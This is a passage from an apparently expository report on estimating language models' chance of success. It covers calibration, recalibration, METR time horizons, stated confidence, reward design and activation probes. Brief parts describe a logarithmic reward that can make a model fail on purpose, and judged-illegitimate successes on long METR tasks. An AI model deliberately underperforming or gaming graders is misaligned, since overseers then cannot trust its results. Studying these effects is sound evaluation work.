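In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found that errors cancel this way in language models. They tested LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The model's ECE was lower on all the subjects combined than on most of them individually. In one example, its ECE was 0.02 on five subjects combined but 250 percent higher on virology alone. Small samples inflate ECE by chance, which probably explains part of the gap, but they found the same pattern on a language-inference test with more questions per group.

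Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to a long list of groups that may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if, within every group on the list and at every level of confidence, average confidence and the observed success rate differ by no more than a small tolerance. The German query about a late fee would count towards the checks on legal, billing, German and short queries.

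The usual procedure starts with any predictor and looks for a group where confidence and success disagree. If the group's confidences are too high by an average of g, it subtracts g from each, and if they are too low by that amount, it adds g. This lowers the Brier score by g² within the group, and by m × g² overall if the group makes up a share m of all queries. The procedure then repeats with another group. Because the Brier score cannot go below zero, the procedure eventually runs out of groups with large gaps. For the forecaster who always says 0.8, lowering the legal confidences to 0.6 and raising the billing ones to 0.9 cuts the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14.

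Multicalibration checks calibration only on listed groups, and two predictors can pass every check and still disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed in 2023 that the queries where they disagree can serve as a new group for correcting them. Suppose that on 300 such queries, a predictor based on topic gives an average success rate of 0.8 and one based on language gives 0.5. They can't both be right. If the model answers 60 percent of those queries correctly, the first predictor is 0.2 too high and the second is 0.1 too low, so correcting both improves both. Repeating this step brings the predictors close together on nearly all queries.

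The reference class problem is therefore much less serious for a company forecasting results over thousands of queries than for a customer with one unusual question. But such forecasts need graded data. In the simplest version of the guarantee, halving the tolerated disagreement requires 32 times as many graded examples.

### Recalibrating an unfamiliar slice

Correcting each group separately requires graded answers from that group, which a company may not have when a new kind of query arrives. Li and colleagues designed a few-shot recalibrator that takes a handful of questions from a new slice (any subset or blend of topics), without graded answers, and predicts how reliable the model's confidence is on that slice.

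Its output is a precision curve, which shows the share of correct answers among those above each confidence threshold. A value of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5 means 80 percent of the answers with confidence above 0.5 are correct. Unlike ECE, the curve doesn't depend on how the predictions are grouped, and users can use it to find the threshold they need for a given level of reliability.

To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues made 20,000 artificial slices by mixing questions from different subjects in random proportions, such as 80 percent algebra and 20 percent virology. The answers to all these questions were already graded, so they could calculate each slice's true curve. They then trained a small language model to predict the curve from 20 ungraded questions. Training penalized overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate lets wrong answers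 through.

They tested the method on 2,000 new slices, seeking a threshold above which at least 90 percent of answers would be right. For Google's PaLM2-Large on MMLU, the recalibrator's threshold met this target on 85 percent of slices. A threshold from a single curve for all subjects met it on 64 percent, and one from a curve estimated directly on the small sample met it on 47 percent. Averaging the separate subjects' curves came closer, meeting the target on 78 percent of slices. It also kept 84 percent of the right answers above its threshold, compared with 80 percent for the recalibrator, so part of the recalibrator's advantage comes from setting stricter thresholds.

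Applying a single correction to all slices could make calibration worse. On the MMLU slices, adjusting PaLM2-Large's confidences with the curve for all subjects raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.063 to 0.082, but on the language-inference slices the same kind of correction lowered it from 0.059 to 0.049.

Twenty ungraded questions can show what a slice is about but not how well the model performs on it. The recalibrator has to assume that the model will do about as well as it did on similar material, so it would fail to detect that a new kind of question is much harder if it looks familiar.

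### How many questions a class rate needs

An evaluator who has graded answers must still allow for sampling error. Suppose they draw n questions at random from a class and grade k answers to each. The measured class rate varies for two reasons: another draw would have picked easier or harder questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Repeating the questions reduces only the second source of variation:

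variance of the measured rate = [variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / k] / n

If half the questions in a class have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.3, the variance of p is 0.09 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.030 |
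| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

Asking a thousand questions once each gives half the standard error of asking a hundred questions ten times each. More repeats of the same hundred questions cannot bring the standard error below 0.030, because a different hundred would have been somewhat easier or harder. If success rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to real models, variation between questions and variation between answers to the same question contribute equally at k = 1, so unlimited repeats reduce the standard error by only 29 percent.

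Repeats make more sense when questions are expensive. Writing a realistic coding task, with tests to grade it, can cost far more than running a model on it once more. The best number of answers per question is

k = √(average of p(1 − p) / variance of p × cost of a question / cost of an answer)

In the example, if a new question costs 30 times as much as another answer, the best k is about seven. An evaluator also needs at least two answers per question to learn how much p varies within the class. With one answer each, the total variance is r(1 − r)/n, where r is the class rate, whether the model solves every question at rate r or always solves a fraction r of the questions and never solves the rest.

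The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws, but test questions often come in families, such as five questions about the same contract. If the evaluator's hundred questions form 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the standard error rises from 0.049 to 0.073. Adding a question from a new family therefore reduces the standard error more than adding one to an existing family.

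### Narrow classes and broad ones

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't specify how reliable they must be, but sampling error gives a rough answer. Suppose the true success rate on legal queries is 0.6 and the company has graded only 20 of them. The standard error of the measured rate is then 11 percentage points. The overall rate, measured on thousands of queries, has almost no sampling error, but it includes other kinds of queries. It is still the better forecast for legal queries if it is within 11 points of the true legal rate. With 200 graded legal queries, it would have to be within 3.5 points.

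Nobody has to choose one figure outright. A common compromise is a weighted average, in which the weight on the narrow class is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of the narrow rate, and τ is how far class rates typically lie from the overall rate. Suppose τ is 0.1, the overall rate is 0.8 and the model got 12 of the 20 legal queries right. The legal data get a weight of 0.45, and the combined estimate is 0.71. If the model had got 120 of 200 right, the weight would rise to 0.89 and the estimate would fall to 0.62. This method takes τ from the classes already measured, so if legal queries are unlike anything the company has seen before, the estimate is pulled towards an average that has little to do with them.

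Lawyers face the same choice when courts have to estimate something from comparable cases. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal by Cheng (2009) to choose between reference classes with statistical tools such as Akaike's Information Criterion. The criterion favors a division into classes that fits the observed results well, but penalizes each extra rate that has to be estimated. An extra rate improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the estimated rates give to the results, by more than 1.

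Suppose the model got 18 of 20 billing queries right and 6 of 10 legal ones. Estimating a separate success rate for each type raises the log-likelihood by 1.8, so the criterion divides the queries. With half as many queries and the same percentages, the gain is only 0.9, so the criterion keeps them together. The criterion makes the choice consistent, but it can compare only the divisions someone proposes, and it doesn't account for how serious a mistake on a legal query would be.

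### Topic, wording and the abilities a task demands

Topic is the easiest way to divide questions, since many test sets already have subject labels and users understand them. But the labels are a weak guide to difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics exam. That average gives the same forecast for a problem known to be very easy and one known to be very hard.

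A program can group questions by similar wording without labels. It converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then checks how often the model correctly answered the questions nearest to a new one. This works if similar questions are similarly hard, but they aren't always. "How many primes are there below 100?" and "How many primes are there below 10²⁰?" differ by only a few characters, but the second is much harder to answer.

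Zhou and colleagues instead classify tasks by the abilities they demand. Of their 18 scales, eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other features that make a task harder. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used a language model with written rubrics to rate 16,108 test questions on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings, and checked the model's ratings against human ones.

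One of the two extra scales, volume, measures how much work a question involves. Ten simple additions graded as one item are much harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but they require no more mathematical skill. The other scale, atypicality, is meant to identify questions a model may have seen in training. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance.

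Demand scales can define a class that crosses topics, such as all tasks that need level 3 reasoning but little specialist knowledge. Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities can also suggest why the model fails. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example in which a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Predictors built on demand ratings did better than those built on embeddings, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

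The test set is too small to use the scales simply as categories. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, and the test set has 16,108 questions, so almost every combination is empty. Any forecast therefore has to assume some pattern that links neighbouring levels. It also depends on a language model rating an unfamiliar task correctly.

### Classes defined by human working time

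METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reduces difficulty to one scale: how long a task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's results:

log(r / (1 − r)) = α − β log₂(t)

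Here r is the class success rate for tasks of length t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how fast r falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which r = 0.5. It measures task difficulty, and agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

A 50 percent rate seldom means an even chance on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every run, failed another third on every run and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. In their data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures,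 compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if every task of a given length were equally hard for a given system. METR's practice of running each task six times therefore adds less information than the number of runs suggests.

As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at about 12 hours. It estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. Models have since exceeded the test's range, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

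Data are scarcest at the task lengths where the leading models now work. The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when METR (2026) announced it. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably. If the success rate for the class is near one half, an estimate from one run of each of 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even with unlimited runs of each task, the standard error would be about 8 points if the tasks' success rates followed Wang's curve. Some runs may also be graded wrongly. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

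The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better established than any particular model's horizon. METR also notes that its professionals lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so such a person would probably need less time than METR measured.

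Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic objection. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen families of tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Outside that range, human time predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work showing that it predicts success less well on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

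In November 2026, METR widened its range of tasks and presented new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A class defined only by hours of human work would group such tasks with programming tasks of the same length, and its average success rate could be badly wrong for both.

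## Asking the model for its chance of success

A class success rate gives every task in the class the same forecast. The simplest way to get a forecast for a particular question is to show the model the question and ask it how likely it is to succeed.

### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their chance of answering a question correctly, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network to compute the probability from the question alone. They had also considered having the model write out a percentage, but early experiments brought no major gains.

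After training on trivia, a 52-billion-parameter model separated the trivia questions it could answer from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a test of completing story passages, its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, lowered that Brier score to 0.108.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt, although the training questions included no such information. P(IK) was 18 percent for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

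The name is slightly misleading, because the estimate is of the chance of success, and a model can succeed without knowledge. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks one of those numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four. The correct forecast is therefore about 0.75, whether or not the model knows what a composite number is.

### Three ways to ask

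The most direct method is stated confidence, where the model writes out a probability. Yang and colleagues give the model the question and ask how likely it is to answer correctly. Their prompt lists ten bands, from "Almost no chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and they tell the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number. That reasoning often takes hundreds of tokens, so an estimate can take about as much compute as an answer. Most later methods need no extra output.

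A method that takes less computation is to ask the model whether it can answer the question correctly, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. The software then reads the scores the model gave to the two words and ignores the reply itself. If "Yes" scored 2 and "No" scored 1, the softmax over the two gives a confidence of 0.73. This usually requires generating only one token, but it also requires access to the scores, which some commercial providers withhold.

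The third method measures agreement among sampled answers as the share that match the most common one. Drawing ten samples means generating ten full answers, so this method is useless for deciding whether a first attempt is worth making.

### When the commonest answer is wrong

Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in eight answers out of ten and Canberra in the other two. Agreement is 0.8, but the success rate is 0.2. Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of Sydney's share. In general, if the most common answer is wrong and makes up a share q of the samples, the success rate is at most 1 − q, so agreement overestimates the success rate by at least 2q − 1.

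Li, He and colleagues call such questions "stably wrong" in *From Sampling to Cognition*. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3-8B and also found questions on which the wrong answers varied. The success rate can be zero in both cases, but they argue that the model's confidence should differ. Their training target is 0.25 for a question the model always gets wrong in the same way, and close to 0 if every wrong answer is different. These targets may describe how firmly the model holds a belief, but 0.25 is too high as a forecast of success.

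Even so, training on this target gave a lower calibration error than training on the measured success rate (7.5 against 10.2 percent for Llama-3-8B, and 7.8 against 14.8 percent for Mistral-7B). The comparison is a poor test of the success rate as a target, because the reward penalized the absolute difference between confidence and target. Such a penalty can favour exaggeration, as the first section showed.

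### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Developers with graded answers to past questions can correct a model's raw confidences. Platt scaling does this with a curve that has two fitted numbers, a and b:

log(s′ / (1 − s′)) = a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b

Here s is the raw confidence and s′ is the corrected one. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.6, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.40.

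Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate does not fall as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of questions had confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with success rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The rate falls between the second group and the third, so the procedure merges them and gives both their average, 0.45. It continues until no group has a lower rate than the one before it. The method can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because it also fits the many accidental rises in a small sample.

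If a is positive, neither method changes how the confidences rank the questions. So if the raw confidences are unrelated to difficulty, the best possible correction replaces them all with the average success rate.

### Results on seven sets of questions

Yang and colleagues tested these methods on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and on gpt-oss-20b. They used TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA for factual recall, GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME for mathematics, and MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA for general exams. They scored each method by its capability loss and fitted the isotonic regression on separate questions (7,473 for TriviaQA).

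Their baseline is a random confidence between 0 and 1, which is easy to beat. Always saying 0.5 has an expected loss 0.083 lower on any set of questions. A harder baseline to beat is a constant forecaster who always states the average success rate, m. That forecaster's loss is the variance of p, which follows from the published figures:

variance of p = loss of the random baseline − 1/3 + m(1 − m)

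For Olmo on TriviaQA, this gives 0.2745 − 0.3333 + 0.2499 = 0.191. Constants calculated this way are accurate only to about 0.02, and in one case the formula gives a slightly negative variance, which is impossible. The constant forecaster also has a small advantage, because m is the average over the test questions themselves.

| Capability loss on TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
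| Constant forecast | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Yes/no probability | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Yes/no probability, recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

Asking Olmo or Qwen for a probability gave worse estimates than using the average as a constant estimate for every question. The same holds on the other six datasets, though some of the differences are within the error of the constants. Across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, raw stated confidence beat the constant in only five, all with gpt-oss-20b, and the yes/no probability beat it in one. Showing the models three worked examples of stated confidence improved the estimates slightly on GSM8K but made them worse on TriviaQA.

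Recalibration brought large improvements, but for Olmo most of them came from learning the average success rate. Olmo's recalibrated stated confidence was never more than 0.013 better than the constant. Its raw confidences contained little information about p, with a rank correlation of 0.40 on the AIME, 0.34 on TriviaQA and between 0.10 and 0.17 on the other five datasets. For gpt-oss-20b the correlation was 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on the AIME, so recalibration had more information to use. The same graded answers can also train a probe, which did better than either recalibrated method in most of the tests with Olmo and Qwen.

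Raw estimates can be far off. Qwen answered about 3 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence missed the success rate by 55 percentage points on average. Recalibration reduced the loss from 0.467 to 0.027, which was still slightly above the loss from predicting a constant.

Agreement among 20 answers, which requires no graded answers, beat the constant in 15 of the 21 combinations. With all three models, it failed on SimpleQA, where the most common answer is usually wrong. Small samples make this worse, because agreement among five answers cannot fall below 0.2 even if all five differ. Going from five answers to 20 cut Olmo's loss on SimpleQA from 0.161 to 0.114, but gpt-oss-20b's loss on TriviaQA rose from 0.127 to 0.141.

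### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Further training can improve how a model ranks questions by its chance of success, which recalibration cannot do. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) used a method called SuffiCE to train models to judge whether a prompt contains enough information for them to answer correctly. The method presents a question with part of its evidence, such as a patient's history and X-ray but no biopsy. A frozen copy of the model answers ten times from that evidence, and p̂ is the share of correct answers. The model in training then receives the same evidence and a choice between A, to answer now, and S, to seek more information. Its confidence c is the softmax probability of A, which takes one pass through the network and no written reasoning.

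Training minimizes a soft-label loss:

loss = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

The label is "soft" because p̂, the share of right answers, can lie between 0 and 1, while an ordinary label is either 0 or 1. If p̂ is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at c = 0.7, 0.69 at c = 0.5 and 0.76 at c = 0.9. The loss is a proper scoring rule and is linear in p̂, so the noise from sampling only ten answers does not change which confidence gives the lowest average loss. Kadavath and colleagues achieved the same effect by duplicating questions.

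A model can be calibrated and still ignore the evidence. Suppose it diagnoses a patient correctly 20 percent of the time from the history alone and 100 percent of the time with the biopsy. A confidence of 0.6 in both situations is right on average but gives a doctor no reason to order the biopsy. Li, Shung and Stadie therefore require confidence to change by as much as the success rate does, which is 80 points here. They prove that the squared error is the sum of two parts, the error in each patient's average and the error in the changes between evidence states. Here the first part is zero and the second is 0.16.

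The tests of SuffiCE used MIMIC, a set of real emergency admissions of patients who had one of four abdominal diseases, and MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The Brier scores below compare confidence with the share of right answers.

| Model and cases | Before training | Platt scaling | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
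| Qwen3.8-27B, MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 |

For Kimi, Platt scaling alone achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. SuffiCE mainly added better ordering, raising Kimi's AUROC on MIMIC from 0.686 to 0.844.

One MedQA case concerns a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy confirms. Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 20 percent of the time from the history alone, 40 percent with an X-ray added and 100 percent with the biopsy as well. Before training with SuffiCE, its confidence was at least 0.96 at all three stages. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. Confidence now rose most when the biopsy was added, as accuracy did, but with the history alone it was still 30 percentage points too high.

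The same happened with questions that require a chain of three facts from separate paragraphs. When the untrained model was given only the first two facts, its confidence was 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. SuffiCE lowered the confidence to 0.16. The clinical test is smaller than its 662 prompts suggest, because they come from only 123 cases. Li, Shung and Stadie chose the evidence in advance and did not test the method with doctors or live patients.

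### Rewards that make honesty pay

Reasoning models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this as an incentive to guess when uncertain. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, has the model state a confidence s with its answer and subtracts the squared error:

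reward = C − (s − C)²

The reward is C − (s − C)², where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (s − p)². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of success, s = p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

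Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward deliberate failure. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.3 scores −0.31 on average, while giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. The model would score higher by failing on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. With the squared penalty, giving the best answer with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, which is better than the 0 for failing on purpose.

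*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the decision to answer or decline. In its setup, each user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least some threshold t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining scores nothing. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the RLCR reward. A model with calibrated confidence can therefore serve users with different thresholds without retraining.

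CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, asks the model for one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. Training adds a squared-error reward for each confidence to the reward for a right answer. The early confidence was hard to train because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and the target for the early confidence is the same for all of them. The signal was so weak that the estimates collapsed to a few values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by first training the early confidence without the other two rewards, for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with the 30-billion one.

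On mathematics problems like those in training, CALIBER had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 for the smaller model, against 0.092 for RLCR. For the larger model, the ECE was 0.022 with CALIBER and 0.029 with RLCR, though RLCR had a slightly better AUROC. These scores are for confidence stated after the answer, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made beforehand. Neither method made confidence reliable on unfamiliar material. On SimpleQA, where the larger model was right 5 percent of the time, the ECE was still 0.399 with CALIBER and 0.437 with RLCR. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains with a squared-error reward and uses confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

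### Whether the model solves the task first

A reasoning model asked for a forecast can still work out the answer first and then report how that went. Of the three models in the seven-dataset benchmark, only gpt-oss-20b ran as a reasoning model, and its stated confidences were by far the best. Even its yes/no estimate took as much compute as a full response, presumably because it reasoned before giving the one-word reply.

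The model's score on the AIME fits this suspicion. About half of the variation in its grades comes from differences between problems, so seeing the true grade of one attempt would remove about half of the uncertainty about p. Someone who saw that grade and made the best possible estimate of p from it would have a capability loss of about 0.053. The model's stated confidence had a loss of 0.058, although it was supposed to judge the question before attempting it. This is not proof, because a very good judge of difficulty could get the same score without solving anything.

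If the model solves the problem first, its forecast may still be accurate, but it saves no computation. Developers can prevent the model from solving first by reading its confidence from the first token, as SuffiCE does, or by requiring a number before any reasoning. In the CALIBER experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model trained only to state its confidence beforehand had an AUROC of 0.508 on mathematics, barely better than guessing. The weak training signal may partly explain this result. SuffiCE reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 from a single token, so a useful forecast does not always require a solution, at least when the main question is whether evidence is missing.

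### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking about something other than confidence may also work better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including the effort the task took, their ability and their confidence. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This exaggerates the gain, because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. Effort was the best rating most often. It worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on factual recall.

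An effort rating of 7 needs recalibration on graded answers before it can serve as a probability forecast. The models also gave these ratings after answering. In a smaller experiment, six models reflected on a single quality, such as confidence or effort, before deciding whether to answer or decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all. Among the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2 percent right after reflecting on confidence and 39.4 percent after reflecting on effort. For GPT 5.2 mini the two figures were 45.6 and 45.7 percent, and for LLaMA 3.3 70B effort did slightly worse than confidence. Accuracy on the chosen questions also depends on how many a model declines, so part of Claude's gain may come from declining more questions. Asking about effort takes little compute, so it is worth testing on a particular model, but its advantage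 over asking about confidence is much less certain before a task than after one.

### Guessing and declining

Many users never ask for a probability and rely on the model to decline when it doesn't know. One way to check this is to calculate the model's guessing rate, which is the number of questions it answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines.

A guessing rate does not measure calibration, because it depends on the confidence a model needs before it answers. A perfectly calibrated model might have a confidence of 0.8 on 50 questions and 0.2 on another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 50 wrong and declines none, a guessing rate of 100 percent. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, it gets 10 wrong and declines 50, and the rate falls to 17 percent. If it declines everything, the rate is zero, though its confidences are the same in all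 three cases. A badly calibrated model can also have a low rate if it declines most questions but gives the rest a confidence of 1.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models decline in roughly this way, by applying a threshold to an internal confidence signal. Strengthening the signal inside Gemma 3 27B made the model decline less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Across the four models in the study, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for its token probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

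A model's threshold for answering can be so low that it hardly ever declines. In the experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Flash gave more informative ratings before answering when it reflected on effort or ability, but it made little use of them. Its accuracy was 52.4 percent when it had to answer every question and at most 53.2 percent when it could decline. A developer could use such ratings to decide which questions the model should answer, rather than leaving that to the model.

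## Reading the chance of success from a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a model's chance of success from the numbers the model computes while processing the question. It leaves the model unchanged and, unlike stated confidence and self-ratings, does not require the model to write anything about itself.

### Building a probe

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token in the prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, each list has 4,096 numbers. The activations at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole question, because each token's activations depend on those of the tokens before it.

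To build a probe, a developer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of training questions and save the activations h at the last token of each, before the model writes anything.
2. Sample several answers to each question, grade them and record the share that are right, p̂.
3. Find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum w · h predicts p̂.
4. Test the weights on questions that played no part in the fitting.

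The simplest way to find the weights is the difference of means. It needs two groups of questions, those the model got right and those it got wrong. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups and μ is the midpoint between them, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (3, 1) scores (0.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.3, slightly on the successful side. The score ranks questions, which is all that AUROC requires, but it needs recalibration before it can serve as a probability.

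Logistic regression produces a probability directly:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimize the same soft-label loss that SuffiCE uses, plus a penalty α‖w‖² on large weights. Without the penalty, thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in a few hundred questions. Logistic regression can give little weight to an activation that varies widely for reasons unrelated to success, whereas the difference of means uses only the averages.

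The developer must also choose a layer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that early layers predicted success poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle layers. The best was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging the activations of all layers. Once the probe exists, each new estimate takes one pass over the question and one weighted sum, which is less computation than generating a single token.

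### From trivia to other subjects

A probe might learn only which trivia topics a model knows badly. To test this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other material. They labelled each question using one answer at temperature 0, so the probes predict success at that setting rather than the average success rate over many samples. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models.

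| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The probes performed well when trained on as few as 160 trivia questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full 48,540. On GSM8K, they stayed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, regardless of how many trivia questions they were trained on.

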